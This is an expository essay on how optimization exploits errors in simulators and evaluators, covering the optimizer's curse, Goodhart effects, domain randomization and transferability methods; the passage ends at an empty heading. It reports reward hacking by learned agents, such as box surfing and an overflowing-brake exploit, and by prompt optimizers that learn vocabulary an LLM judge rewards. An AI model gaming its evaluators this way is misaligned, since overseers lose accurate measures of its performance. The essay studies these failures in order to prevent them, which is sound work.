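# Engineering remedies against search that exploits flawed simulators and evaluators

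## How search finds the errors in a simulator or evaluator

Engineers solve many problems by search, in which a program generates candidate designs, plans or answers, scores each one and keeps the best. Testing every candidate in reality would usually be too slow or too dangerous, so the score comes from a stand-in. For a robot, the stand-in is a simulator, a program or learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. Whatever assigns the score is an evaluator. For computer code or written answers, it may be a test suite, a proof checker or a language model acting as judge. Every stand-in is wrong about some candidates, and a program that searches hard for a high score tends to select candidates whose scores are too high.

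In a well-documented case at OpenAI, agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to exploit a flaw in their simulator's physics. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The hiders gained a point when no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite reward. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of movable boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in over ramps, and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. MuJoCo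 allowed an agent to apply a force to itself whether or not it touched the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could move both itself and the box.

The reward that the seekers collected inside MuJoCo is a proxy score, the score that the search optimizes. The true score is the result that the designers want, measured in reality or by a better instrument. Here it would be the success of a strategy under real physics. An exploit, such as box surfing, is a candidate whose proxy score is high because of an error in the simulator or evaluator. The search budget is the amount of optimization, here the number of games. If the researchers had stopped at 110 million games, they would have seen inventive play but no box surfing.

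Search finds other exploits right away. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, describes Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They created a braking force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored zero force as a perfectly gentle landing.

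### The optimizer's curse

A search can also mislead its users when the evaluator has no bug, only random error. Picking the highest score favours candidates whose errors happened to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The chosen option therefore falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

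Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the normal distribution. The proof compares the pick, which is the option with the highest estimate, with the best option, which has the highest true value. An option's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero, so the pick's averages zero or more.

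The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst chooses correctly 73% of the time. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21. The original article gave much lower figures for disappointment, 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after tracing them to an error in their simulation model.

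In most searches the candidates vary in quality, and a simple model shows how much the curse then inflates the winner's score. Let each candidate's true score and measurement error be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy score be their sum. The search uses best-of-N, which draws a number of candidates, here K, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The expected maximum of K standard normal variables is about 1.54 for K = 10, 3.24 for K = 1,000 and 4.86 for K = 1,000,000. Proxy scores have variance 2, so the winner's proxy score averages √2 times those figures. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of the winner's proxy score is quality. The winner's true score therefore averages the expected maximum divided by √2, or about 1.09, 2.29 and 3.44. It keeps rising with K, although on average half of the apparent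 gain is error at every K.

The split is even because the variances are equal. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general rule for normal variables. The real share of the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate is s² / (s² + e²), where s² is the variance of true quality among the candidates and e² is the variance of the error particular to each. If the error variance is four times the quality variance, only a fifth of the advantage is real.

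Hu and Tang also measured the effect in GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and returns the version that scores best on a fixed set of validation questions. With 16 validation questions, accuracy on a question-classification task rose by 38.8 percentage points on those questions but by only 19.2 points on 600 fresh ones. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The formula predicted the direction of these effects better than their size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, because GEPA had already used the same questions to choose which versions to build on.

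Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation. In the model with equal variances, this halves every proxy score. That removes the bias from the forecast but does not change the ranking, so the same candidate wins. Shrinking the scores can change the choice only if some are less reliable than others.

### A rare exploit

In the same pool, one candidate in 10,000 now exploits a flaw. Its true score is 0, but it outscores every candidate that does not exploit the flaw, much as Feldt's overflowing brakes did. If p is the share of such candidates, the search selects one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, the chance that K draws include at least one.

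| Candidates drawn (K) | Winner's proxy score, no exploit in the pool | Winner's true score, no exploit in the pool | Chance that the exploit wins | Expected true score with the exploit in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

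With the exploit in the pool, the expected true score climbs until K is around 1,000 and then collapses, while the proxy score keeps rising. This is overoptimization, in which further search raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. An ordinary experiment at K = 100 would not detect the problem, because the two pools differ there by only about 0.02. Scoring the winner a second time on new questions would expose a lucky score, but not an overflowing brake, which gets full marks on every run.

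Blind sampling is also the mildest kind of search. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a best-of-N search can return only what the original model produces, so its chance of finding an exploit depends on how often the model produces that exploit and on the number of draws. Training, by contrast, builds on partial successes and can make behaviour common that was once extremely unlikely. For example, random play would hardly ever produce the whole sequence of ramp, box and ride.

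### Which errors do the damage

An error does harm only if it changes which candidate wins. A judge that adds ten points to every answer inflates the scores but doesn't change the winner. Smith and Winkler make a related point about two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is high, so the chosen option looks too good on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average bias disappears.

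Correlation between evaluators has the opposite effect. Suppose several judges score each answer and the search uses their average. Independent mistakes largely cancel. But if all the judges overrate the same confident-sounding answer, perhaps because they learned from similar data, averaging leaves the mistake in place and the search can exploit it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, distinguish this mistake from a harmless offset that is the same for every answer. Here, "shared error" means only the harmful kind, whether it is common to all the judges in a group or all the simulators in a collection.

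The size of the largest errors also matters. Normal errors have light tails, so extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. In the formal definition given in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), that probability multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity for every positive t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

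*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that paper grew out of, explains why the tails matter. A very high proxy score requires a large sum of quality and error. If both are normally distributed, a large sum most likely comes from a moderately large amount of each, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. If both have heavy tails, one huge value is likelier than two large ones, so the winner is almost all quality or almost all error. If the error has the heavier tail, the winner is almost all error, and Kwa and colleagues prove that hard enough selection then yields no more true quality than no selection. Afrin and Shihab show that when the error's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the overstatement grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of K.

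Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome, because the favourable results also assume that a candidate's error is independent of its quality. The essay gives an example in which the two are related. True quality is normal with variance 1. The evaluator measures candidates perfectly unless their quality lies between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with variance 4. This evaluator is strictly more accurate than one that makes such errors on every candidate. But at very high proxy scores, mediocre candidates with large positive errors are far more common than excellent candidates measured correctly, so the winner's expected true quality never gets above about 1, however long the search runs. If the evaluator made the same kind of errors on every candidate, the winner's expected true quality would grow without limit.

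A reply to the essay rejects the independence assumption more broadly. It argues that an expert usually judges proposals well, but that a proposal full of skilful manipulation breaks the link between judgement and merit in a way that doesn't resemble random noise. This seems right for exploits in general. The same property that made Feldt's brakes bad also made them score well, so their scores were not a matter of luck.

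Search can also find errors in a learned simulator or evaluator by reaching situations far from its training data. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which an agent practised the video game Doom entirely inside a world model, a simulator learned from recordings of play. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and even put out fireballs as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a strategy that exploits the world model's errors will fail in the real environment, usually because it leads to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

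Search can exploit a model's errors even when the model's average accuracy is good. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments. The optimizer picks the treatment at the far end of the line, where the real outcome is zero, so the predicted benefit is entirely an artefact of the model.

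*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this drift as the general mechanism, in which strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Wahi argues that distance doesn't explain everything, since an evaluator can also be badly wrong about ordinary outputs. In a production system that Wahi describes, one prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. Keeping a search close to familiar text offers little protection against this kind of exploit, because the words it uses are already common.

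A hand-written physics engine has no training data, and its weak spots are the conditions that its programmers did not check. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a soft-robot simulator that saved computing time by taking coarser time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Their undersides then sank into the ground between steps, and the force that the simulator applied to correct this pushed them along.

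### Measuring the search budget

The simplest measure of search pressure is a count of candidates in best-of-N, iterations of a planner, evaluations in an evolutionary run, or steps or episodes in training. These counts are hard to compare across methods, because a thousand training steps and a thousand samples may put very different amounts of pressure on the same evaluator.

A common alternative for policies (the rules by which an agent or language model chooses what to do) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. The reference policy is the trusted or original behaviour from which the search starts. The divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new policy than under the reference policy. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten candidates, 5.9 for a thousand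 and 12.8 for a million. KL divergence puts sampling and training on a common scale, but it measures only how far behaviour has moved, not whether it has moved towards an exploit.

Measuring search by the number of evaluator calls can mislead, because a remedy that slows the search can look safer for that reason alone. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA 1,000 evaluations, the version with 256 validation questions found only three candidates and made a tenth as many revision attempts as the version with 16. The more careful evaluator used more evaluations on each candidate, so it faced less search.

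### Where the remedies act

A designer can change the simulator or evaluator, the score it gives the search, or the set of candidates the search may consider. Domain randomization changes the simulator by training a policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, so that a trick that depends on one exact value of friction, for example, no longer works. The policy can still exploit a flaw that all the simulators share. Domain randomization is also relevant to simulation optimization bias, which is roboticists' term for the optimizer's curse in simulation.

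Hardening repairs the simulator or evaluator directly. In the worked example, this means driving p towards zero, which is difficult because p includes exploits nobody has found yet. Early versions of the hide-and-seek world had no edges, and Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the play area, but the agents later discovered box surfing and a way to push ramps out through the new walls.

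Pessimism lowers a candidate's score in proportion to the uncertainty of the prediction behind it. Designers often estimate that uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of models trained to make the same prediction. Pessimism can demote the one bad candidate in 10,000 only if something marks that candidate as uncertain. Staying close to a reference policy can change the score, through a penalty for departing from the policy, or the set of candidates, through a hard limit. Restricting the available actions always changes the set of candidates, and usually removes some legitimate ones along with the exploits.

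A remedy has held up if the true score does not fall from its peak as the search budget grows. This definition sets no minimum height for the peak, so refusing to search at all would satisfy it. Remedies also have drawbacks, which show most at small budgets. Suppose a remedy removes the exploit from the worked example but otherwise lowers the true score by 0.2 at every K. The true score then drops from 1.76 to 1.57 at K = 100, but rises from 1.00 to 2.52 at K = 10,000. We can also judge a remedy only at the budgets that somebody has tried. An exploit with a frequency of one in a billion has a 99% chance of not appearing in ten million draws.

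## Training across randomized simulators

A simulator of a robot arm needs a value for the table's friction, which nobody knows exactly. Domain randomization replaces the single best guess with a range of values, and the search looks for one policy that does well on average across that range. Engineers then run that policy on the real robot, usually without further training.

The designer first chooses which parameters to vary. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, recommends starting with the few that matter most for the task. For example, the length of a pendulum is vital to balancing it, while the mass of an idealized rolling ball does not affect its motion. Common choices include masses, friction, motor efficiency, sensor noise and the delay between a command and the movement. If the robot uses a camera, designers also vary colours,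 lighting and the camera's position. The designer then assigns each parameter a probability distribution, such as a uniform one from half to twice the measured value.

At the start of each training episode, the program randomly draws a value for every parameter and usually keeps these values until the episode ends. It adds up the reward the policy earns during the episode. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over many episodes. If J(θ, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy θ in a simulator with parameters ξ, the proxy score is now the average of J(θ, ξ) over random draws of ξ.

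Some parameters can't change during an episode. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues give the example of a stack of cubes whose sides suddenly change length, so that the cubes lose contact or overlap. But sensor noise and random pushes can safely vary from one moment to the next.

### Which exploits randomization removes

Averaging scores across randomized simulators works against an exploit that needs a particular parameter value. Suppose a legitimate policy scores 2 in every simulator, while an exploit scores 10 if the friction lies in a narrow band and 0 otherwise. The exploit scores higher in a single simulator whose friction lies in that band. But if only 5% of random draws fall in the band, the exploit averages 0.5 across all draws, which is below the legitimate policy's 2.

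This protection depends on how much the exploit scores as well as how often it works. An exploit that scored 100 in the same 5% of draws would average 5 and win. Physics glitches can produce very large scores, so capping the reward helps.

Randomization does nothing about an exploit that works in every sampled simulator. The box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game depended on a rule that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Varying the weight of the boxes or the friction of the floor would have left that rule in place. Similarly, if a simulator's contact model lets a robot's feet sink into the floor and then pushes them out too hard, sampling more versions with different masses won't expose the error, because every version shares it.

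A designer can sometimes take an error that all the simulators share and make it vary among them. For example, the soft robots described earlier exploited coarse time steps. Randomizing the length of the time step might have stopped that exploit from working, but the designer would first have had to suspect that the time step was a source of error.

A policy with memory can infer from the last few seconds which kind of simulator it is in and adapt. This is useful on a real robot, whose exact friction is also unknown. But such a policy could also use the exploit only in the 5% of simulators where it works and act as the honest policy does in the rest. It would average 2.4, more than the honest policy, so training would favour it. The real robot would then be at risk only if its friction fell in the band where the exploit works, or if the policy wrongly inferred that it did.

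### Early versions

Jakobi and colleagues used an early version of this now popular method in 1995, when they evolved robot controllers in a simulator that added random noise to the sensors and motors. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues call this arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Current methods differ mainly in that they change the simulator's physical parameters directly.

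Jakobi went further in 1997 with minimal simulations, which model only the few features of the world that the desired behaviour depends on. Everything else in the simulation varies so much from trial to trial that controllers cannot evolve to rely on it. Jakobi argued that a controller that performed reliably in such a simulation would also work in reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation was. This is true only if the designer varies the inaccurate features. An error that nobody has noticed stays the same in every trial, so a controller can evolve to rely on it.

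Ha and Schmidhuber applied a similar idea to their learned version of Doom, in which the agent had found a way to stop the monsters from shooting. Their world model assigns probabilities to many possible next moments and draws one of them, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated game was almost deterministic. The agent survived there for an average of 2,086 time steps but lasted only 193 in the real game, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. At 1.15, the added randomness made the trick unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge fireballs. It survived for 918 steps in the simulated game and 1,092 in the real one. At 1.3, the simulated game became harder and the resulting agent was worse, surviving for 732 steps in simulation and 753 in the real game.

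### The simulation optimization bias

No program can train on every possible simulator, so it uses a sample. A thorough search then finds policies that suit the sample especially well, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this effect with the simulation optimization bias:

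bias(n) = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ)

Here Ĵₙ(θ) is the average score of policy θ in n simulators sampled from a distribution, and J(θ) is its average score over the whole distribution. E is the average over all possible samples. The bias is therefore the expected score of the best policy for a sample, measured on that sample, minus the best average score any policy can achieve over the whole distribution.

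The bias is never negative, for much the same reason as in the proof of the optimizer's curse. Let θ* be the best policy over the whole distribution. In any sample, the winner scores at least as well as θ*. The score of θ* averages J(θ*) over all samples, so the winner's average score is at least J(θ*), the second term in the formula.

Adding simulators never increases the bias. Leaving out each simulator in turn from a sample of n + 1 gives n + 1 smaller samples of size n. Any policy's average score on the full sample equals the mean of its average scores on the smaller samples. The winner on the full sample scores no higher on each smaller sample than that sample's own winner, so its score on the full sample is at most the mean of the smaller samples' winning scores. The expected winning score is therefore no higher for n + 1 simulators than for n, and the second term of the formula doesn't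 depend on n.

In an invented example of how fast the bias can shrink, half of all simulated tables are slippery and half are sticky. One policy scores 1 on slippery tables and 0 on sticky ones, and another does the reverse. A third, more careful policy scores 0.6 on both. The third policy is the best over the whole distribution, since the other two each average 0.5.

| Simulators in the sample (n) | Winner's average score in the sample | Bias |
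|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.001 |

A specialist always wins with a perfect score when there is only one simulator, but nearly every sample of a hundred simulators has a balanced enough mix of tables for the careful policy to win.

Suppose a fourth policy exploits an error that all the simulators share, scoring 1 in every simulator and 0 in reality. It wins or ties for first place in every sample, whatever the value of n. It is also the best policy over the whole distribution of simulators, where it scores 1. The bias is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, although the winning policy may be useless on a real table. The simulation optimization bias measures only how far a search has fitted its policy to the simulators it drew, not the effect of errors common to all simulators.

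### SPOTA's stopping rule

Computing the bias exactly would require the best policy for the whole distribution, which is unknown. Muratore, Gienger and Peters therefore designed SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), which estimates a related quantity by training other policies to compare with its own.

Each round begins by training a candidate policy on a sample of simulators, five in the first round. SPOTA then trains 20 rivals, each starting from the candidate and using a fresh sample of simulators. It compares the candidate with each rival in the simulators on which that rival trained, using the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. If the rivals do much better, this suggests that policies are still gaining too much from fitting their own samples, or that the candidate is simply poor.

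This is because the expected margin is the sum of the simulation optimization bias for samples of that size and the candidate's optimality gap. The optimality gap is the difference between the candidate's average score over the whole distribution and the best possible average score. Neither the bias nor the gap can be negative, so if the expected margin is small, both are small.

SPOTA next resamples the observed margins 1,000 times to compute an upper limit for the average margin at roughly 95% confidence. If the limit is below a threshold chosen by the designer, training stops. If not, SPOTA increases the number of simulators and runs another round. The rule therefore determines how many simulators are used in training, while each policy always gets 400 training iterations. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every round involves training 21 policies. With the published settings,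 only about a fifth of the simulated experience goes into training the policy that the robot will use.

The estimate also depends on how good the rivals are. Reinforcement learning often stops at a mediocre solution, so a rival can score lower than the candidate even in the simulators it was trained on. SPOTA then looks for a better rival among the other rivals and counts the margin as zero if it finds none. A weak training algorithm would therefore make almost any candidate look safe.

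Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two machines. The ball-balancer uses two motors to tilt a plate and bring a rolling ball to its centre. The cart-pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. For comparison, they trained policies in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values. These policies solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in 2 of 40 trials on the real ball-balancer and in none of 10 on the real cart-pole.

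SPOTA's stopping thresholds were 50 points of reward on the ball-balancer and 60 on the cart-pole, and the final limits were 46.42 and 55.14. Most trials of the randomized policies on the real machines succeeded, but these trials included policies from EPOpt, an earlier method that also randomizes the simulator and has no such stopping rule. The results are therefore good evidence for randomization but much weaker evidence that the stopping rule improves on it.

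EPOpt also differs in training for the worst draws, here the worst fifth, instead of the average draw. This would defeat the exploit that scored 100 in 5% of simulators, because the exploit scores 0 in all of the worst ones. EPOpt's policies gave up some performance under normal conditions to do better under difficult ones, such as low friction.

Every policy lost more performance in the move to reality on the cart-pole than on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cause is the badly worn plastic gear that drives the cart along its rail, which their simulator doesn't model. If so, the cause was missing from every simulator in the sample, and SPOTA could not detect it. SPOTA's confidence limit assumes that the real machine is a possible draw from the distribution of simulators. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a physical system.

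### A pushed puck and a Rubik's cube

Two earlier projects made the method well known. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters widely. The mass of each part of the arm, for example, ranged from a quarter to four times its standard value. Training took about 100 million time steps, or roughly seven weeks of robot time, which 100 processor cores simulated in eight hours.

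The cleanest comparison is between two memoryless policies with the same type of network. The one trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials on the real arm, while the one trained without it failed in all 10. A policy with memory, also trained with randomization, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. It did just as well after the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how the puck slid.

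Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy that had memory while keeping some simulator parameters fixed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed arm masses, to 48% with fixed puck friction, to 29% with a constant delay between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. Each figure is based on 12 to 27 trials, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the largest losses came from leaving out imperfections in timing and sensing, which a designer focused on the physics of pushing might easily overlook.

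In 2019, OpenAI used much more computation to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. A separate program worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. The project introduced automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulator and widens the range of a parameter whenever the policy performs well enough at the edge of that range. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials with a fully scrambled cube, the best policy completed at least half of the moves in six and solved the cube in two.

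### Robots that follow written instructions

The most detailed recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 real-world trials to find out which kinds of randomization help these models. They trained one model on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell. The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks.

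| What varied during training | Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background textures | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 46% | 34% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance, and combining all five worked best. Randomizing the camera position or the background at every time step, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by another 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task. Jin and colleagues kept the table height and the distracting objects fixed within each episode, because changing them would have disrupted the task.

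These models learned by copying demonstrations, which involves no search for a high score. The table therefore shows how well randomization prepares a model for unfamiliar conditions, but provides little evidence about exploits.

In a further experiment that did include a search, Jin and colleagues took a model that had only copied demonstrations and continued its training with reinforcement learning in the simulator. Training in a single, imperfect simulator without randomization raised average success on the real robot from 5.6% to 33.4%, and training with randomization raised it to 42.8%. Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes rose more, from 18.4% to 53.4% and 70.8% respectively. The gap between simulated and real success therefore widened from about 13 points to 20 and then 28. A developer who looked only at the simulated results would have overestimated the robot's real performance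 by a growing margin, even though that performance was also improving.

### Tool-using language agents

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended domain randomization to language models that call external software tools, such as a search service or a database. These agents usually train on clean examples, but in use they encounter spelling mistakes, two tools with the same name, misleading descriptions and services that time out. The test applies 22 such disturbances, each based on a documented fault or published study, to 199 tasks.

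They then trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples, each disturbed in one of 16 ways. They compared it with a public model of the same size that had been given the same training on clean examples. Their model scored 64.3% on undisturbed tasks, nearly the same as the public model's 63.8%. On disturbed tasks, their model scored 46.3% and the public model scored 40.4%.

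The benefit varied with the type of disturbance. Misleading information about tools, such as a false hint that one is faster or cheaper, lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 45 points and the randomized model's by 33. Adding confusing duplicates of tools lowered both models' accuracy by about 14 points, even though the randomized model had trained with such duplicates. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model of this size lacks the capacity to tell them apart.

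Surprisingly, the randomized model also coped better with timeouts and other failures while a tool was running, though it had never encountered these in training. They lowered its accuracy by 23 points, compared with 32 for the ordinary model. It had become more persistent. When it failed a task with such failures, it had given up without another attempt 34% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary model.

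Randomization can therefore help with some errors that the designer left out, if a general habit such as trying again is enough to handle them. Training on the disturbance being tested works better. On tasks with misleading tool information, training on other kinds of disturbance raised accuracy from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. The study supports randomization as preparation for messy conditions, but does not show that it protects against search. All the tests used artificial disturbances, and none involved an agent exploiting a faulty simulator.

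### The price of randomization

A policy that has to work in every simulator can't take full advantage of any one of them. This drawback is easy to see in racing, where driving cautiously means driving slowly. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a small racing car on a 17-metre track. They multiplied the simulator's parameters by random factors with standard deviations of 0, 2%, 5% or 10%, and measured each policy over 20 laps.

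Increasing the variation in tyre friction gave slower laps but kept the car closer to the track. Varying all the car's parameters, including its mass and weight distribution, produced policies that were slower and strayed further off the track than those trained with varied friction alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues point out that their policy has no memory. It can't identify which version of the car it is driving, so it has to drive in a way that suits them all. The policy in the puck experiment had memory, which may explain how it handled a sixteenfold range of arm masses.

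The designer also has to choose the range over which each parameter varies. According to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, too little variation has no effect and too much prevents the policy from learning. The number of simulations needed to estimate a policy's average score grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Extreme values can also make a simulator numerically unstable, for example when a body is very light. An unstable simulator may contain exploits that the original didn't have, and a policy that uses them may score high enough there to have the best average across all the simulators. Automatic methods reduce the manual work by widening the ranges during training or by fitting them to data from the real robot, but the designer still has to decide which parameters to vary.

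Engineers disagree about how much randomization is worthwhile. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, reports that heavy randomization has become less popular because it makes policies too conservative. Teams now put more effort into system identification, which means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, however, describe a consensus that greater accuracy alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality.

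The racing results suggest combining measurement with randomization. Czechmanowski and colleagues first fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of recorded driving and then found a moderate amount of randomization useful. Their best policy beat an expert human driver's fastest lap by 0.286 seconds. Using both methods makes sense because measurement can correct an error that all the simulators share, while randomization covers the remaining uncertainty.

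### What happens as training gets longer

In most of these projects, the program draws a new simulator for every episode, so longer training also uses more simulators. The puck experiment used about 100 million time steps in episodes of 100 steps, or roughly a million simulators. With so many, overfitting the policy to the sample should hardly matter. But errors shared by all the simulators remain, and longer training gives the search more opportunities to find them. Koos and colleagues suspected in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly.

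Testing this would require saving a policy at many points during training and running every saved version on a real robot. Few studies have done anything similar. Peng and colleagues plotted success against training length only in simulation, and tested the final policies on the real arm. Muratore, Gienger and Peters varied the number of simulators but not the length of training. Jin and colleagues measured real-world success only before and after reinforcement learning, and two measurements are too few to locate a peak between or beyond them.

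OpenAI's robot hand comes closest to testing how longer search affects real performance. The best policy completed half of the moves in six of its ten trials and solved the cube in two. A policy trained with less computation completed half of the moves in three of ten and solved the cube in one. More training went with better real performance, even at an enormous computing budget. But automatic randomization also widened the ranges as training went on, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer search from that of more varied simulators. Ten trials per policy are also too few to rule out luck.

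## Penalizing uncertain predictions of a simulator or world model

Domain randomization protects only against errors in the parameters that the designer thought to vary. Pessimism requires only an estimate of where the predictions are unreliable, but that estimate must also be reliable for the unusual candidates that a long search finds.

### Learning from a few real trials

The most direct way to find a simulator's errors is to compare it with reality. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which makes this comparison during an evolutionary search. The test robot had four legs, eight motors and a gait that depended on only two numbers. The proxy score was the distance the simulated robot walked in ten seconds. When evolution used the simulator alone, the best gaits covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation but 411 mm on the real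 robot. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly and was least accurate for fast, unstable gaits.

Because there were only two parameters, the researchers could map the whole search space with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. In one corner, gaits that scored very well in simulation were nearly useless in reality, but many gaits elsewhere covered more than 900 mm in both. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a decent gait if the search avoided that corner.

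A transferability function scores how well each candidate's simulated behaviour matches its real behaviour. Few projects can run thousands of real trials, so the approach estimates this function from about ten. A population of 40 controllers evolves for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the controller that differs most from the others runs on the real robot, and the program measures how far the real path departs from the simulated one. It predicts the mismatch for an untested controller by averaging the measured mismatches, giving more weight to trials with a similar simulated distance, body height and final heading. Evolution then favours controllers that walk far in simulation and have a small predicted mismatch. At the end, the researchers take the fastest controller whose predicted transferability is above a chosen threshold.

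The program could instead have learned to predict the real walking distance directly. Mouret and colleagues argue that this is harder, because the program would have to learn the physics of a walking robot from a handful of trials. A crude rule may be enough to recognize a bad simulation. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a height limit would catch many of these cases.

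The chosen gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality. They also went further on the real robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included optimizing directly on the robot with 20 tests, fine-tuning a simulated solution on the robot, and learning the real distance from trials. They still fell well short of the best possible real gait, which covered about 1,500 mm. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) later used the same approach to evolve a collection of walking gaits.

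Real trials can expose an error that nobody suspected, even one present in every randomized simulator. But the program has to use those trials to predict whether untested controllers will transfer, and it will predict that an exploit transfers if the exploit looks much like a legitimate gait in height, distance and heading. A longer search would at least bring more real trials, each on a controller that the search was considering at the time. The experiment stopped at 200 generations, so it doesn't show how well this works over a much longer run.

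### When no further trials are possible

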